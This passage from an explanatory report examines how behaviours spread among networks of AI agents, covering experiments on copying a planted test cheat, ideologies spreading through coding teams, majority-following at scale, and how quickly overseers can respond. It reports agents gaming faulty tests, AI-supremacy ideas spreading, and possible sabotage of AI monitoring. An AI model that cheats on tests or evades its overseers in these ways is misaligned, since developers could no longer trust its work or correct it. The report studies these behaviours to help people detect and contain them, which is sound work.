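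Vaid then built networks of 256 agents that worked in rounds. In each network, Vaid instructed one agent to always cheat, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Every agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours but was not told whether the system had accepted it. On one programming problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

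The planted agent's six neighbours made up at most 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so it cannot have directly caused most of the 11% to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail the faulty test without cheating. This suggests that some of the early growth came from many agents facing the same obstacle, as the adding-up view predicts. Contact probably added to it.

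On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, even though the networks again contained a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested in smaller groups, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases after seeing an accepted cheat. Among AI agents, b can be close to zero for one model or problem and high for another.

The results also only partly support the group-level view. In many of the experiments Vaid planted the record, so agents were reacting to text rather than to a live partner. When the record presented the cheat as an agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. A developer could therefore have found most of this tendency by showing a planted record to one agent at a time. Vaid's paper is a single-author preprint and tested only programming tasks, though Vaid fixed the design and analysis of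 each experiment in advance.

### How the layout of contacts changes the pace

Doubling is possible only while adopters keep meeting agents that have not yet seen the behaviour. In half the conditions Vaid compared, agents sat on a grid where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. One cheat on this grid can reach at most 6 agents in the first round, 18 by the second, 36 by the third and 60 by the fourth, even if every agent copies it. If the links are random, the first six contacts could each have five new contacts, so the behaviour could reach 36 agents by the second round and most of the network by the third.

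The measured difference was much smaller, with cheating reaching 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in grids. Vaid notes that the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference. The layout would also matter less if cheating started in many places at once.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a clearer bottleneck with ideas they had bred to spread. They told one of six coding agents to promote an ideology, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI, and let the team work for 30 turns. An idea could take over a team when the first agent could message everyone. When it had to pass through an intermediary, it usually stopped there, although the researchers had bred the ideas for teams without one. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions nearly stopped them.

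Although the researchers supplied both the idea and its first promoter, the results suggest that a company could slow the spread by routing messages through a few agents and warning those agents. A board or library that every agent reads removes that protection.

### Does a larger group take longer to agree?

The logistic equation describes how a behaviour spreads when agents copy it from individuals. If agents follow the majority instead, the size of the group can determine whether they ever agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied this in groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a version of which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

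Half the agents started with each of two meaningless options. One at a time, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree, and they earned nothing by agreeing. If m is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second, the chance that an agent chooses the first was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

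for nearly every model. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the crowd. In a group split 60 to 40, an agent with β = 1 chooses the larger side about 60% of the time, so the majority barely holds its share. With β = 3 it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up with one another.

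A few agents keep choosing the other side at random, which can prevent full agreement even when the majority is growing. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group can agree quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to agree grows logarithmically with group size above that threshold but exponentially below it, so in practice a large group below the threshold never agrees.

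With most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could be and still reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached their limit at 1,000. The timings for the largest groups come from very few runs, with three at 500 agents and one at 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Newer models may have no such limit. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that β stayed level or rose slightly as groups of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini grew from 20 agents to 500. If there is no limit, overseers cannot rely on large groups to break up on their own.

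Researchers disagree about what caused the older limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to how models read long lists: they recognise a large majority at any group size but become worse at noticing a narrow one as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and given models simple counting tasks of various lengths. They found no major difference in performance, so they linked the effect to the social framing of the question. An easy test would be to show agents the totals instead of the list. If large groups then agreed, a public vote counter would be enough to remove the limit.

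Group size has a different effect in the naming game, where agents meet in pairs instead of seeing everyone's choice. Flint and colleagues found that small groups often settled quickly on whichever word gained an early lead by chance. Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word, and the number of rounds they needed levelled off. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. The researchers simulated the largest groups using the models' measured choices, which made such sizes feasible but left out anything the agents might have said to each other.

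None of this shows that a thousand agents could carry out a plan together. In Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), De Marzo says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can cooperate on complex tasks. The agents were choosing between options that had no consequences, and there was no right answer.

Following the majority also makes it harder for a new behaviour to spread. If one agent out of 100 tries something new and the others have β = 3, each of them has about a 0.3% chance of adopting the new behaviour when it next chooses. If 55 agents have already adopted it, the chance is 65%. A behaviour that spreads only through conformity may therefore stay rare for a long time, then take over quickly once something else has brought it near half the group.

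### When steady improvement looks sudden

Some abrupt changes come from how people measure them. Suppose a group has to complete 20 independent steps in a row, and a single failure ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Success rate of each step | Success rate of the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
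| 99.9% | 98% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the task's success rate. Someone who records only finished tasks could think the group had suddenly gained a new ability.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument about single language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew larger. The paper showed that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, such as requiring every digit of an answer to be right, and that performance improved smoothly with partial credit.

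Sudden changes can still be harmful. If a dangerous project needs all 20 steps, the risk of its success rises from 36% to 82%, regardless of the partial scores. But a developer that measures individual steps can anticipate the change by calculating roughly when the whole task will become feasible.

Contact between agents can produce the same kind of jump. If a second agent catches every error and each failed step gets one more attempt, the success rate rises from 95% to 99.75% for each step and from 36% to 95% for the whole task. A single agent with the same budget would gain just as much if it checked its own work equally well, so the improvement would not require a group, even though it would look like a group ability.

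Other jumps would remain under any sensible measure. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, a very large group stays evenly divided at β = 0.9 but settles at about 75 to 25 at β = 1.1. The lean towards one side is zero until β passes 1, so giving partial credit would not remove the threshold. To tell the two kinds of jump apart, researchers can increase the number of agents or their contact in small steps and record what each agent does, as well as whether the group succeeds. If individual behaviour changes gradually and the formula for independent steps predicts the group's results, the measure explains the jump. If the formula fails, the agents' influence on one another is a better candidate.

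### The time left for a response

People have to notice a new behaviour, understand that it matters and respond, and any of these steps can take longer than the spread. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged roughly ten messages and files a minute, day and night. The investigators needed a model to do most of their reading afterwards, and an overseer would also need one to follow the exchanges in real time. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, expects sabotage of such work to be a greater concern with future models.

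Noticing new group behaviour is not enough. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff saw a message board and let the run continue. Even a response within a day, which probably happened with the German wiki, would have been far too slow for the mathematics swarm.

Delay also makes a correction less effective. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated when the shared record did not show whether the system had accepted an earlier cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 out of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before a system labels any work as accepted,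 and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Starting with fresh agents helped more. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An operator may therefore undo much of the damage by replacing agents quickly, provided the cheat is no longer in the files the new agents read.

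Automatic limits, such as the circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose, could take effect before a person has understood the problem. In the group of 100 whose adopters double every 5 minutes, an alarm at the fifth case leaves about 21 minutes until half the agents are involved, which is too short for someone who needs an hour to investigate. If the alarm also freezes the shared library, the investigator can take the hour, but every false alarm will also stop the honest agents' work.
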